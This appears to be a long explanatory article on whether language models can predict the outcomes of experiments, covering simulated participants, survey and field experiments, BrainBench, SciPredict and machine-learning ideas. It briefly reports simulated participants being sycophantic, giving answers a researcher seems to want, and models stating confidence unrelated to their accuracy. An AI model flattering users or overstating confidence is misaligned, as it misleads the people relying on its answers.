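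The changes were often small. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective", which turns a result about certain patients into a general rule. Chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralise like this. Asking them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the number of overgeneralised conclusions.

An experiment might find that emotional advertising raised purchase intent among students who had never tried a certain coffee. A manager who reads only that emotional advertising raises purchase intent would miss the most important condition, even though the chatbot used the right paper and reported a real finding.

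## Experiments rerun with simulated participants

To study whether emotional advertising raises purchase intent, a researcher can also have a chatbot play the participants in an experiment, instead of asking it whether the hypothesis is true. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 published experiments this way with three models. The models reproduced most of the original main effects, but they also produced significant results in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown no significant effect.

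### How a simulated experiment works

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed an early version of the method, which they called a Turing Experiment. The aim is to imitate a whole sample of different people rather than one typical person. For the coffee experiment, it might work like this:

1. The researcher writes short descriptions of 200 invented people, such as a 34-year-old nurse who drinks coffee every morning, and randomly assigns 100 to each advertisement.
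2. A program starts a separate session for each person, gives the model the description and tells it to answer as that person would.
3. The model receives the text of one advertisement and rates, from 1 to 7, how likely the person is to buy the coffee.
4. The researcher averages the ratings in each group, subtracts one average from the other and runs the usual significance test.

The effect is the difference between the two groups. No prompt mentions the hypothesis, so neither a tendency to answer "true" nor an assumption that most published hypotheses are supported can influence the result.

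Other biases can still affect the results. Stanford University (2025) reports that simulated participants often give answers that are biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's, and that they don't generalise well to new settings. A sycophantic model might infer the experiment's purpose and give the answer the researcher seems to want, as some human participants do.

The researcher can also bias the result by rewording the prompts until the simulation agrees with the original study. Aher and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting prompts without looking at the experimental outcomes.

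### 156 experiments from psychology and management

Cui and colleagues chose scenario-based experiments, in which people read about an invented situation and say how they would react. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, they first considered having AI fill in survey questionnaires but soon dropped the idea. Scenarios seemed more suitable because even human participants don't need personal experience of the situation.

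The experiments came from five leading journals, including the Academy of Management Journal, and were at most about ten years old. The researchers ran them with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and analysed the answers with the same software and, as far as possible, the same steps as the original studies. Nature Computational Science published the final version of the paper in 2025.

With the original materials, a model sometimes misinterpreted a concept familiar to people or gave identical answers in every run. The team added explanations and instructed the models to represent a more varied population. It is unclear whether they made these changes without knowing how the results compared with the original results, as Aher and colleagues recommend.

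In total, they ran nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 tests of interactions, which is the statistical name for moderation.

| Outcome | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73–81% |
| Interactions replicated | 46–63% |
| Original null results that became significant | 68–83% |
| Size of effects compared with the human studies | About 2–3 times as large |

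Simulations produced a significant result surprisingly often where people had shown no effect (third row), almost as often as where people had shown a main effect (first row). The real gap is probably a little wider, because the first row presumably leaves out significant effects in the wrong direction, while the third row includes them. Even so, a manager who got a significant result from such a simulation would have learned little about whether a human experiment would also produce one.

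Replication rates were also significantly lower for socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. Companies train chatbots to avoid offensive answers, which makes the chatbots poor stand-ins for people who hold prejudices.

### Why null results become significant

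Ning Li, one of the three researchers, suggests that the models produce less noise than people. Human participants get distracted and differ from one another in ways unrelated to the experiment. Simulated participants all come from the same model, so their answers vary less within each group.

Suppose emotional advertising raises purchase intent by only 0.1 points. With 100 real people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a measured difference of 0.1 gives a P value of about 0.64. If simulated participants show the same difference but have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the P value is about 0.02, so the result is statistically significant only because their answers vary less.

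Lower noise also inflates the effect size, which grows here from 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations. Some of the larger effects that Cui and colleagues found may therefore come from uniform answers rather than stronger reactions, although Li thinks the models also produced bigger differences between groups.

Some of the new significant results may reflect real effects that the original researchers missed. With 100 people in each group, a typical effect in persuasion research reaches significance about 30 per cent of the time. If a simulation made the same effect two or three times as large, it would reach significance 80 to 99 per cent of the time.

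But missed effects are unlikely to explain all of the new results. If the simulated groups have no underlying difference, only about 5 per cent of tests will be significant, however uniform the answers are. For between 68 and 83 per cent to be significant without the models producing spurious effects beyond that rate, at least two-thirds to four-fifths of the original null results would have to be missed real effects. This is possible, but it seems high. The models probably also responded to some differences between conditions that people ignored.

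The models' responses to wording may be part of the reason. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even those of CENTAUR, which other researchers had trained on answers from psychology experiments. Two conditions of an experiment often differ by only a few words, so a model that responds to those words differently from people may produce an effect that people don't show, or miss one that they do.

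### Comparison with the 719 hypotheses

These results resemble those of the ChatGPT study. In 2025, ChatGPT wrongly answered "true" about 84 per cent of the time for unsupported hypotheses, and the simulations found an effect for 68 to 83 per cent of the original null results. Both methods also had more trouble with moderation than with main effects.

Models also overpredicted effects when they simulated participants, who received no hypothesis to confirm. The predisposition to confirm statements that Cicek and colleagues blamed therefore cannot explain all overprediction, and removing the true-or-false question would not be enough to make a model good at recognising null results.

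The two percentages are similar, but the errors behind them could easily have unrelated causes. ChatGPT could have answered "true" because it judged that most published hypotheses are supported. A simulated participant judges only the scenario, but a trivial difference between groups can still pass the researcher's significance test and count as a finding.

Both studies also treat a non-significant result as the right answer. The econometrics paper *Large Language Models* (2024) cites Cui and colleagues as evidence that models produce more "falsely significant" findings than people do. "Falsely" is too strong, because some of the human null results were probably mistaken.

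The weaker results for interactions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Human studies usually measure interactions less precisely than main effects, so more of the published interactions may be flukes. If a model failed to reproduce a fluke, the replication rate would fall even though the model had simulated people accurately.

### Predicting 469 effects from survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer used the same method on research that leaves out fewer failed predictions. For a 2026 study in Nature, they assembled 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70 experiments. They recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop a prediction that failed.

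The researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the messages and questions from each experiment. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as in the coffee example, and checked the resulting effects against the real ones.

The predicted and actual effects correlated strongly. The Nature abstract gives no figure, but *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, which means the predictions account for about 72 per cent of the variation in the measured effects (0.85 squared).

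Some of the studies may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers separately examined those not published or posted online before its training cutoff. The correlation remained high. This is much better evidence against memorisation than Cui and colleagues could offer, because all their experiments came from journals. Predictions from open-weight models also correlated well with the real effects.

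The simulations were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooling means averaging many people's guesses, and the average is usually more accurate than a typical individual's guess because some errors cancel. The ChatGPT study lacked this comparison because it had no human forecasters. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so the people and the model must have made partly different mistakes.

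GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, predicting them to be about twice their actual size. A manager who used it to forecast the gain from a campaign would therefore expect far too much, even if GPT-4 picked the right campaign.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried the method on another 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower than in the main archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Some effects are hard to predict, so a drop in accuracy isn't necessarily due to a weakness particular to the model.

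Among Americans, predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Predicting individuals is harder still. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", simulations based on particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. A simulated sample can still have roughly the right average if some twins are too enthusiastic and others too critical.

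### How a good ranking can hide absent effects

The survey experiments suggest that models predict effects well, while the 156 scenario experiments suggest that they find effects in almost every case. Both can be true, because correlation doesn't measure the ability to recognise a null result.

Suppose a company compares five new coffee advertisements with its current one, using 500 people for each. The answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points among real people and 0.5 in a simulation. Each simulated effect is twice the real effect plus 0.1 points.

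| New advertisement | Effect on real people | P value | Simulated effect | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.3 | < 0.001 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 | < 0.001 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.7 | < 0.001 |
| E | 0.4 | < 0.001 | 0.9 | < 0.001 |

The simulation ranks all five advertisements correctly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real effects. Adding the same amount to every prediction, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change a correlation. But the simulation also shows a significant effect for all five advertisements, including A, which has no real effect. Scored the way Cicek and colleagues scored ChatGPT, it would get all three supported hypotheses right and both unsupported ones wrong.

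Real predictions are messier than this, which makes small effects particularly hard to detect. If a model's predictions are typically off by 0.15 points, they can reliably separate an effect of 0.8 from one of 0.1, but not an effect of 0.1 from none. A set of experiments with some large effects can therefore produce a high correlation even if the model can't tell small effects from no effect.

So a simulation is more useful for choosing between advertisements than for deciding whether any of them is worth the money. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested several practical uses, including pilot studies, choosing between interventions and identifying effects that need replication. They also tested a harmful use, which was to identify the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model could refuse to write such posts and still help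 someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

Researchers could correct the simulated effects if they knew how large the errors were. In the coffee example, they would subtract 0.1 from each effect and halve the remainder. But they can only learn those numbers by testing some of the advertisements on real people, and the correction may not carry over to other products or audiences. *Large Language Models* therefore recommends using simulated participants to amplify a human sample rather than replace it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) also calls simulated samples unreliable as replacements and mainly studies ways to combine model predictions with human data.

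Training on human answers can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained models on them. This improved the models' predictions even for studies outside the training set.

### Field experiments

Field experiments measure what people actually do, such as whether they click on an advertisement or give to charity, while scenario and survey experiments record what people say they think or would do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested GPT models on 276 papers reporting field experiments, published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024.

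They gave the model a description of each experiment and asked it to choose between three possible conclusions, such as that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it, or have no relationship with it. They describe this as simulation, but they did not simulate participants. The task is closer to the one in the ChatGPT study than to the simulations, except that the model received the details of the experiment and an explicit "no relationship" option.

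Claude 3 Opus extracted the experimental settings and conclusions from each paper, then wrote the two wrong options. The researchers checked its work and threw out 377 conclusions, nearly a quarter of the total, that were incomprehensible or did not appear in the paper, leaving 1,261.

The researchers asked each question 20 times. GPT-4o chose the right conclusion 75 per cent of the time with a simple prompt, and 78 per cent when it first had to list the factors that mattered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 61 and 68 per cent of the time with the same two prompts.

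Guessing at random among three options would be right 33 per cent of the time. But if nearly all the conclusions reported some effect, a model that never chose "no relationship" and guessed the direction would be right about half the time. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for conclusions of no effect. Their result therefore shows that GPT-4o is fairly good at predicting the direction of an effect, but not that it can tell when there is none.

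In the field experiments, GPT-4o was right nearly every time on 71 per cent of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18 per cent, so asking again would have revealed only about a fifth to a quarter of its errors. ChatGPT's answers to the 719 hypotheses followed much the same pattern, and most of its errors recurred when the question was repeated.

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their own analysis only weakly supports this. They tested whether a conclusion's topic and its positive or negative context predicted GPT-4o's accuracy. For the version that scored 78 per cent, these factors explained less than 2 per cent of the variation, and the overall statistical model was not significant (P = 0.32).

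They also looked for signs of memorisation. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, yet it did better on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because economists often circulate working papers years before journal publication, and the training data may have included earlier versions of some 2024 papers. Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a stricter check, using only studies that had not appeared online in any form. Researchers have since run similar tests of direct prediction on newer models, using experiments that could not have been in their training data.

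### Models rarely propose that nothing will happen

The hypotheses a model generates, like its predictions, could show which results it rates as likely. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, using 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

The researchers extracted the research problem and its background from each preprint. They discarded an extract if any sentence in it was too similar to the preprint's own hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the rest. A classifier identified the proposed hypotheses that explicitly predicted no effect, no relationship or no difference.

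Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every one of the 26 models did so even less often. The models included reasoning models and two research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously, but their main text supports only the weaker claim that models do so less often than people.

They attribute this to publication bias, which leaves models with few null results to learn from. Bao and colleagues add that language models compress their training data, which makes rare kinds of reasoning even rarer. Both points could also help explain why ChatGPT accepted so many failed predictions. But proposing hypotheses is a different task from judging them. Someone asked for interesting ideas about coffee advertising would seldom suggest that it has no effect, even if they suspected this.

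Bao and colleagues also tested AI models as judges of hypotheses. They had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, including how likely each one was to be true, and asked three AI systems to do the same. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, though agreement was highest on likelihood of being true. The systems' ratings clustered in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

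Asking for a rating may therefore be little better than asking a true-or-false question, because a chatbot that rates nearly every idea as fairly likely gives the user little more information than one that keeps answering "true". However, the comparison was with scientists' opinions rather than experimental results, so some of the disagreement may be due to the scientists' mistakes.

AI may also be making null results rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share with at least one null claim had been rising, perhaps because of preregistration and other reforms, but it fell in both fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The fall was steeper in medicine, where researchers use AI more. Bao and colleagues attribute the change to language models, but the timing doesn't rule out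 other causes, and an abstract may omit a null result that appears in the full paper.

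## Newer models predicting experiments they have not read about

The strongest models of late 2026 predict experiments far better than GPT-3.5 did, but their accuracy depends on the subject and the form of the question. In October 2026, researchers reported that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score 82 per cent of the time. Always giving the same answer would have scored less than 60 per cent. In another 2026 test, slightly older models were wrong about three-quarters of the time or more on new experiments in physics, biology and chemistry.

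### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast 24 results of an experiment on anger at work. The 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, each saw, heard or read about somebody reacting to an incident at work, either angrily or not. They rated that person on six traits, such as competence and warmth. Each of the 24 results was the effect of anger on one trait's rating, for one combination of the person's gender and the participant's.

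Nobody had published the results, and the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended in September 2021, a few months after the experiment, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them. Lippert and colleagues asked each model for the forecasts 50 times and averaged the answers. The correlation between the averaged forecasts and the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 0.87 for a group of 119 researchers.

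The two high figures are less impressive than they look. Anger changed the six ratings by very different amounts while gender mattered little, so a forecaster mainly had to know which traits anger affects most. The averaged forecasts of two groups of mostly students that Lippert and colleagues recruited in Auckland also correlated with the results at 0.84 and 0.92. But these groups were much worse than GPT-4 and the researchers at predicting the size of the effects, with average squared errors of 0.17 and 0.13, compared with 0.03 and 0.02.

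GPT-3.5 may have been somewhat better at predicting than its correlation of 0.07 suggests. It sometimes returned 25 numbers instead of 24, and Lippert and colleagues discarded seven of its 50 answers. A model that puts its numbers against the wrong items in a list can have a low correlation even if its predictions about anger are reasonable.

GPT-3.5 showed almost no ability to forecast this experiment, yet it scored 76.5 per cent on the 719 hypotheses in the ChatGPT study. That is consistent with the earlier calculation that answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76 per cent. When so many hypotheses are supported, a true-or-false test can fail to show even a large improvement in forecasting. The gain of 3.5 percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini is therefore weak evidence that AI had barely improved.

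Lippert and colleagues also let the students revise their forecasts. One group could consult a GPT-4 chatbot, and its median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. The other could search the web, and its median error fell from 0.30 to 0.28. Only the chatbot group's improvement was statistically significant, but the two improvements did not differ significantly from each other (P = 0.11), so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than a web search.

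### Choosing the real abstract from two

A test can avoid the base-rate problem by pairing every true finding with a false version. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the Journal of Neuroscience in 2023 and changed the result in each, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They left the background and methods alone. The test-taker has to pick the original from each pair, so always answering "true" is impossible and guessing scores 50 per cent.

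The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4 per cent. The experts averaged 66.2 per cent on the answers where they rated their own expertise highest.

The models' 81.4 per cent is a much better result than ChatGPT's 80 per cent on the 719 hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues adjusted ChatGPT's score by assuming that chance agreement was 50 per cent. That assumption was wrong for their sample but is right for BrainBench, where the same adjustment gives a kappa of 0.63 for the models and 0.27 for the experts. ChatGPT's kappa in 2025 was at most 0.23.

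Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which abstract was real. They measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the text before it. If a model gave every token in the original abstract a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. If it gave every token in the altered version a probability of 0.4, the perplexity would be 2.5. Luo and colleagues counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

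Memorisation probably does not explain the result. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, and it beat the experts too. When they showed the models only the altered sentences, accuracy fell sharply, so the models must also have used the background and methods. That background may have contained hints, however, because scientists write their abstracts after they know the results. A manager with an untested idea for a campaign cannot give a chatbot a background written by someone who already knows the outcome.

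*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did well on BrainBench. People could hardly learn neuroscience from such text, so a model can evidently predict results without processing language as people do. Prediction scores are therefore a poor measure of the understanding that Cicek and colleagues found lacking in ChatGPT.

BrainBench also leaves out the hardest part of the ChatGPT study. Judging by the instructions given to the people and the model that altered the abstracts, the false version usually reports a different effect rather than no effect. A model that always predicted an effect could still score highly.

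### New results in physics, biology and chemistry

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025. They chose that date to fall after the models' training cutoffs, and turned off web search so the models could not look up the results. The newest models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025.

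One question concerns 23 white-faced capuchin monkeys and 20 brown capuchins. To measure social tolerance, researchers scattered pieces of apple over a small area and recorded what share of each group fed there together. To measure problem-solving, they gave the monkeys three puzzle boxes that took between one and three steps to open. The model has to choose the most likely outcome:

- A: the two species are equally tolerant and equally good at solving problems.
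- B: white-faced capuchins are the more tolerant species and the better problem-solvers.
- C: white-faced capuchins are the less tolerant species and the worse problem-solvers.
- D: white-faced capuchins are the more tolerant species but the worse problem-solvers.

Someone who knows that brown capuchins use tools and tolerate company while doing so can rule out B and probably D. Choosing between A and C is harder, because an experiment with 43 monkeys could easily miss a real difference. But scientists seldom publish a paper because two species turned out the same, so C is the better guess, and it is correct. Guessing from the base rate can therefore help here too, though it isn't enough on its own. In the ChatGPT study, the hypothesis might have been that the more tolerant species solves more problems, and someone could have answered "true" without knowing anything about monkeys.

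About 40 per cent of the questions are multiple-choice like this one. Another 32 per cent ask for an answer in words, which Gemini 3 Pro graded against criteria that experts wrote. The remaining 28 per cent ask for a number. For example, one asks how far the output of an optical device drifted in 16 minutes, and only answers between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels count as correct.

Models scored between 14 and 26 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro got 25.3 per cent right without extra background information, Claude Opus 4.5 got 23.1 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 20.6 per cent. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions close to their own subjects and got 20.3 per cent right. With 405 questions, luck could plausibly explain Gemini's lead over the experts.

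These scores are low even for a difficult test. A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and got all the others wrong would score about 10 to 13 per cent, and the weakest models did little better. Newer models have probably improved, because models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, also tended to do better on SciPredict. But the correlation was only about 0.46, so progress on exams is an unreliable guide to progress on predicting experiments.

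When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts that experts had selected, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Adding facts that a model already knew usually helped too. Most models did worse when they had to write their own background notes first than when they had no notes. In the test on field experiments, however, GPT-4o did slightly better after listing the factors that mattered. A manager would probably do better to supply the relevant facts than to rely on a chatbot to produce them.

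### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if people know which forecasts to trust. Strictly, a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence come true 80 per cent of the time. SciPredict used ratings from 1 to 5 instead of percentages, so it could only test whether accuracy rose with the rating.

Models and experts rated their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the question, and its feasibility, meaning whether someone could predict the result without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on questions they rated least feasible to about 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever feasibility or confidence they reported.

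Suppose an expert and a model each answer 100 questions. The expert rates 20 as highly predictable and gets 16 of those right, but only 4 of the other 80. The model also gets 20 right in total, but its correct answers are spread evenly across its ratings. If a company acts only on each one's 20 highest-rated predictions, the expert will be right 16 times and the model 4 times. A model that rated every answer 20 per cent likely to be right would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help the company choose which predictions to act on.

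Average confidence by subject shows part of the difference between people and models:

| | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' accuracy | 8.8% | 23.2% | 26.0% |
| Experts' confidence (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy | 15.7% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's confidence | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy | 26.1% | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro's confidence | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

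The experts were clearly less confident in chemistry, where they did worst. Claude's confidence was only slightly lower there, although its accuracy was about 10 points lower than in the other subjects. Gemini's accuracy was similar in all three subjects, so its confidence should not have varied much. But its average confidence of more than 4 out of 5 is far too high for a model that is wrong three times out of four.

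Experts can often tell when an earlier result answers a question. One expert, asked to predict a ratio from a particle-physics experiment, rated the question very feasible because an earlier run of the same experiment had given a ratio of about 0.4. The expert answered 0.4, the upper limit of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40.

The models got more answers right on questions that experts had rated as predictable, so their knowledge varied by question, but their own ratings did not reflect this. Asking a person in the field whether a result is predictable may therefore be a better way to decide whether to trust a chatbot's prediction than relying on the chatbot's own rating.

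Every model tested on BrainBench was more accurate when it was more confident, which seems to conflict with this. But Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Commercial services often don't reveal those probabilities, so a ChatGPT user usually has to rely on the confidence it states, or on whether its answer changes when asked again. Cicek and colleagues don't report asking ChatGPT how confident it was.

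### Machine-learning ideas that may not work

The most recent of these tests comes closest to measuring whether models can recognise a plausible idea that will fail. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing programs that compete on eight tasks, such as identifying a dog's breed from a photograph. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 wrote and implemented the ideas.

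Half of the ideas were supposed to make the program worse. The instructions ruled out sabotage and asked for changes that "a competent researcher might genuinely propose in good faith". Each also had to include the reasons a supporter would give. These ideas therefore resemble unsupported marketing hypotheses, which also sound sensible.

The models' predictions about their own ideas were often wrong. The ideas that Fable 5.1 predicted would improve the score did so 88 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 52 per cent for Kimi K3. Between 15 and 27 per cent of the ideas that the models predicted would worsen the score improved it. Overall, about 43 per cent of the ideas improved the score.

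Bansal and colleagues then asked five models to predict the new score for each idea. They gave the models the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the changed code, and told them that changes can help, hurt or do nothing. After leaving out failed runs and unusable predictions, they analysed 269 ideas. They measured score changes in standard deviations to combine tasks with different scoring systems.

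| Model | Right direction | R² | Average prediction per unit of actual change | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column is R² divided by the column before it.

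All five models beat the rule of always predicting a worse score, which would have been right less than 60 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for ideas that helped and ideas that did not. But even if Opus 5.5 judged every helpful idea correctly, it must have judged roughly two-thirds of the others correctly to reach 82 per cent overall. GPT-5 mini judged 16.4 per cent of the unsupported hypotheses correctly.

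That comparison does not show that Opus 5.5 would do equally well on marketing hypotheses. Opus 5.5 had the full code and a warning that ideas often fail, and Cicek and colleagues describe no equivalent of either in the ChatGPT study. All eight tasks also come from past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The experiments were new, but the models' training data probably included a great deal about what works on those tasks.

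R² is the share of the variation in actual changes explained by a straight-line fit to the predicted changes. A value of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70 per cent of the gain from the best idea, compared with 36 per cent for Kimi K3. So a company that can run only a few experiments could already save time by using a strong model to choose them.

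Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But somebody deciding whether to try an idea knows only the prediction, and would expect too large an improvement by taking it at face value. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8.

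Both can be true because the predictions are imperfect. The largest actual changes are partly due to things the model did not foresee, and the largest predictions include some of the model's mistakes. The actual change is therefore likely to be somewhat smaller than the model predicts. In the simulated survey experiments, for example, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size.

More reasoning helped only the stronger models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for the other two models. Results from free chatbots may therefore understate what a strong model can do with more reasoning.

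Success also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments but 0.39 for the one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02, with the lowest score on a task that involved identifying leaves.

Two of the ideas show why. One program had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that showed whether the giver's username was known. Only a successful request has a giver, so this column largely reveals the answer. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54. The other idea was a technical change that simplified the starting point of the dog-breed program. GPT-6 Astra intended it to lower the score and Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. Careful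 reading was enough to predict the first result, but the second depended on how a particular program would respond to training.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the measured changes may be noise, which no forecaster could have predicted. They also found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

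ChatGPT's score of 80 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 20 per cent that experts scored in SciPredict, because the tests differ in how easy it is to be right without any knowledge of the subject.

| Test | Form of answer | Score without subject knowledge | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 719 hypotheses (2025) | True or false | At least 76% (always "true") | 80% | Not tested |
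| BrainBench | One of two abstracts | 50% (guessing) | 81.4% on average | 63.4% |
| SciPredict | Choice, words or number | About 10–13% (guessing on multiple choice) | 14–26% | About 20% |
| Machine-learning ideas | Score goes up or down | Less than 60% (always "down") | 69–82% | Not tested |

Whether a model gets a question right can depend on the form of the answer as well as on what it knows. Suppose emotional advertising raises purchase intent by 0.4 points and a model predicts a rise of 0.8. The model will be right if it has to judge whether the hypothesis is true, or choose between a rise, a fall and no change, but wrong if it has to give a number and the accepted range is 0.3 to 0.5. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for nearly all the models.

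It is better to compare each model with the score it could have got without subject knowledge. ChatGPT scored at most 4 percentage points higher than always answering "true" would have, while Opus 5.5 scored more than 20 points higher than the best constant answer. Even this comparison is rough, since consumers, brain cells and computer programs may not be equally predictable.

### A rerun with a current model

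A brief search in December 2026 found no rerun of the 719 hypotheses on a current model or a model with web search, though one may exist. It also found no figures for the tests of other AI tools that Washington State University mentions.

A rerun with the same hypotheses would be hard to interpret now, because a current model may have seen many of the articles in training, and one with web search could open them. A high score might mean only that the model recalled or found the results. That ability would still be useful to a manager who wants to know what researchers have found, but the score would be weak evidence of how the model would judge a new idea.

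A fairer test would use hypotheses from articles published after the model's training data ends, with web search turned off. The model should also give a probability for each hypothesis, because when most of them are true, "true" can be the best answer even for a doubtful one.

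## Predicting which published findings hold up when repeated

Even if the test were repeated with articles the model had not seen, it would still grade the model against what a single paper reported. When researchers in a programme called SCORE tested 274 published findings again with new data, only 55.1 per cent held up. Someone who knew exactly which hypotheses were true could therefore agree with the papers less often than ChatGPT did. Predicting which findings will hold up is a different task from predicting what a paper reported. Experts have been right about seven times in ten, and automated methods somewhat less often.

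### Repeating 274 findings

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its finding appears again. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted a faster way to judge research.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report the replications. The 274 claims came from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Tyner and colleagues left out claims that something had no effect, so all 274 correspond to supported hypotheses in the ChatGPT study.

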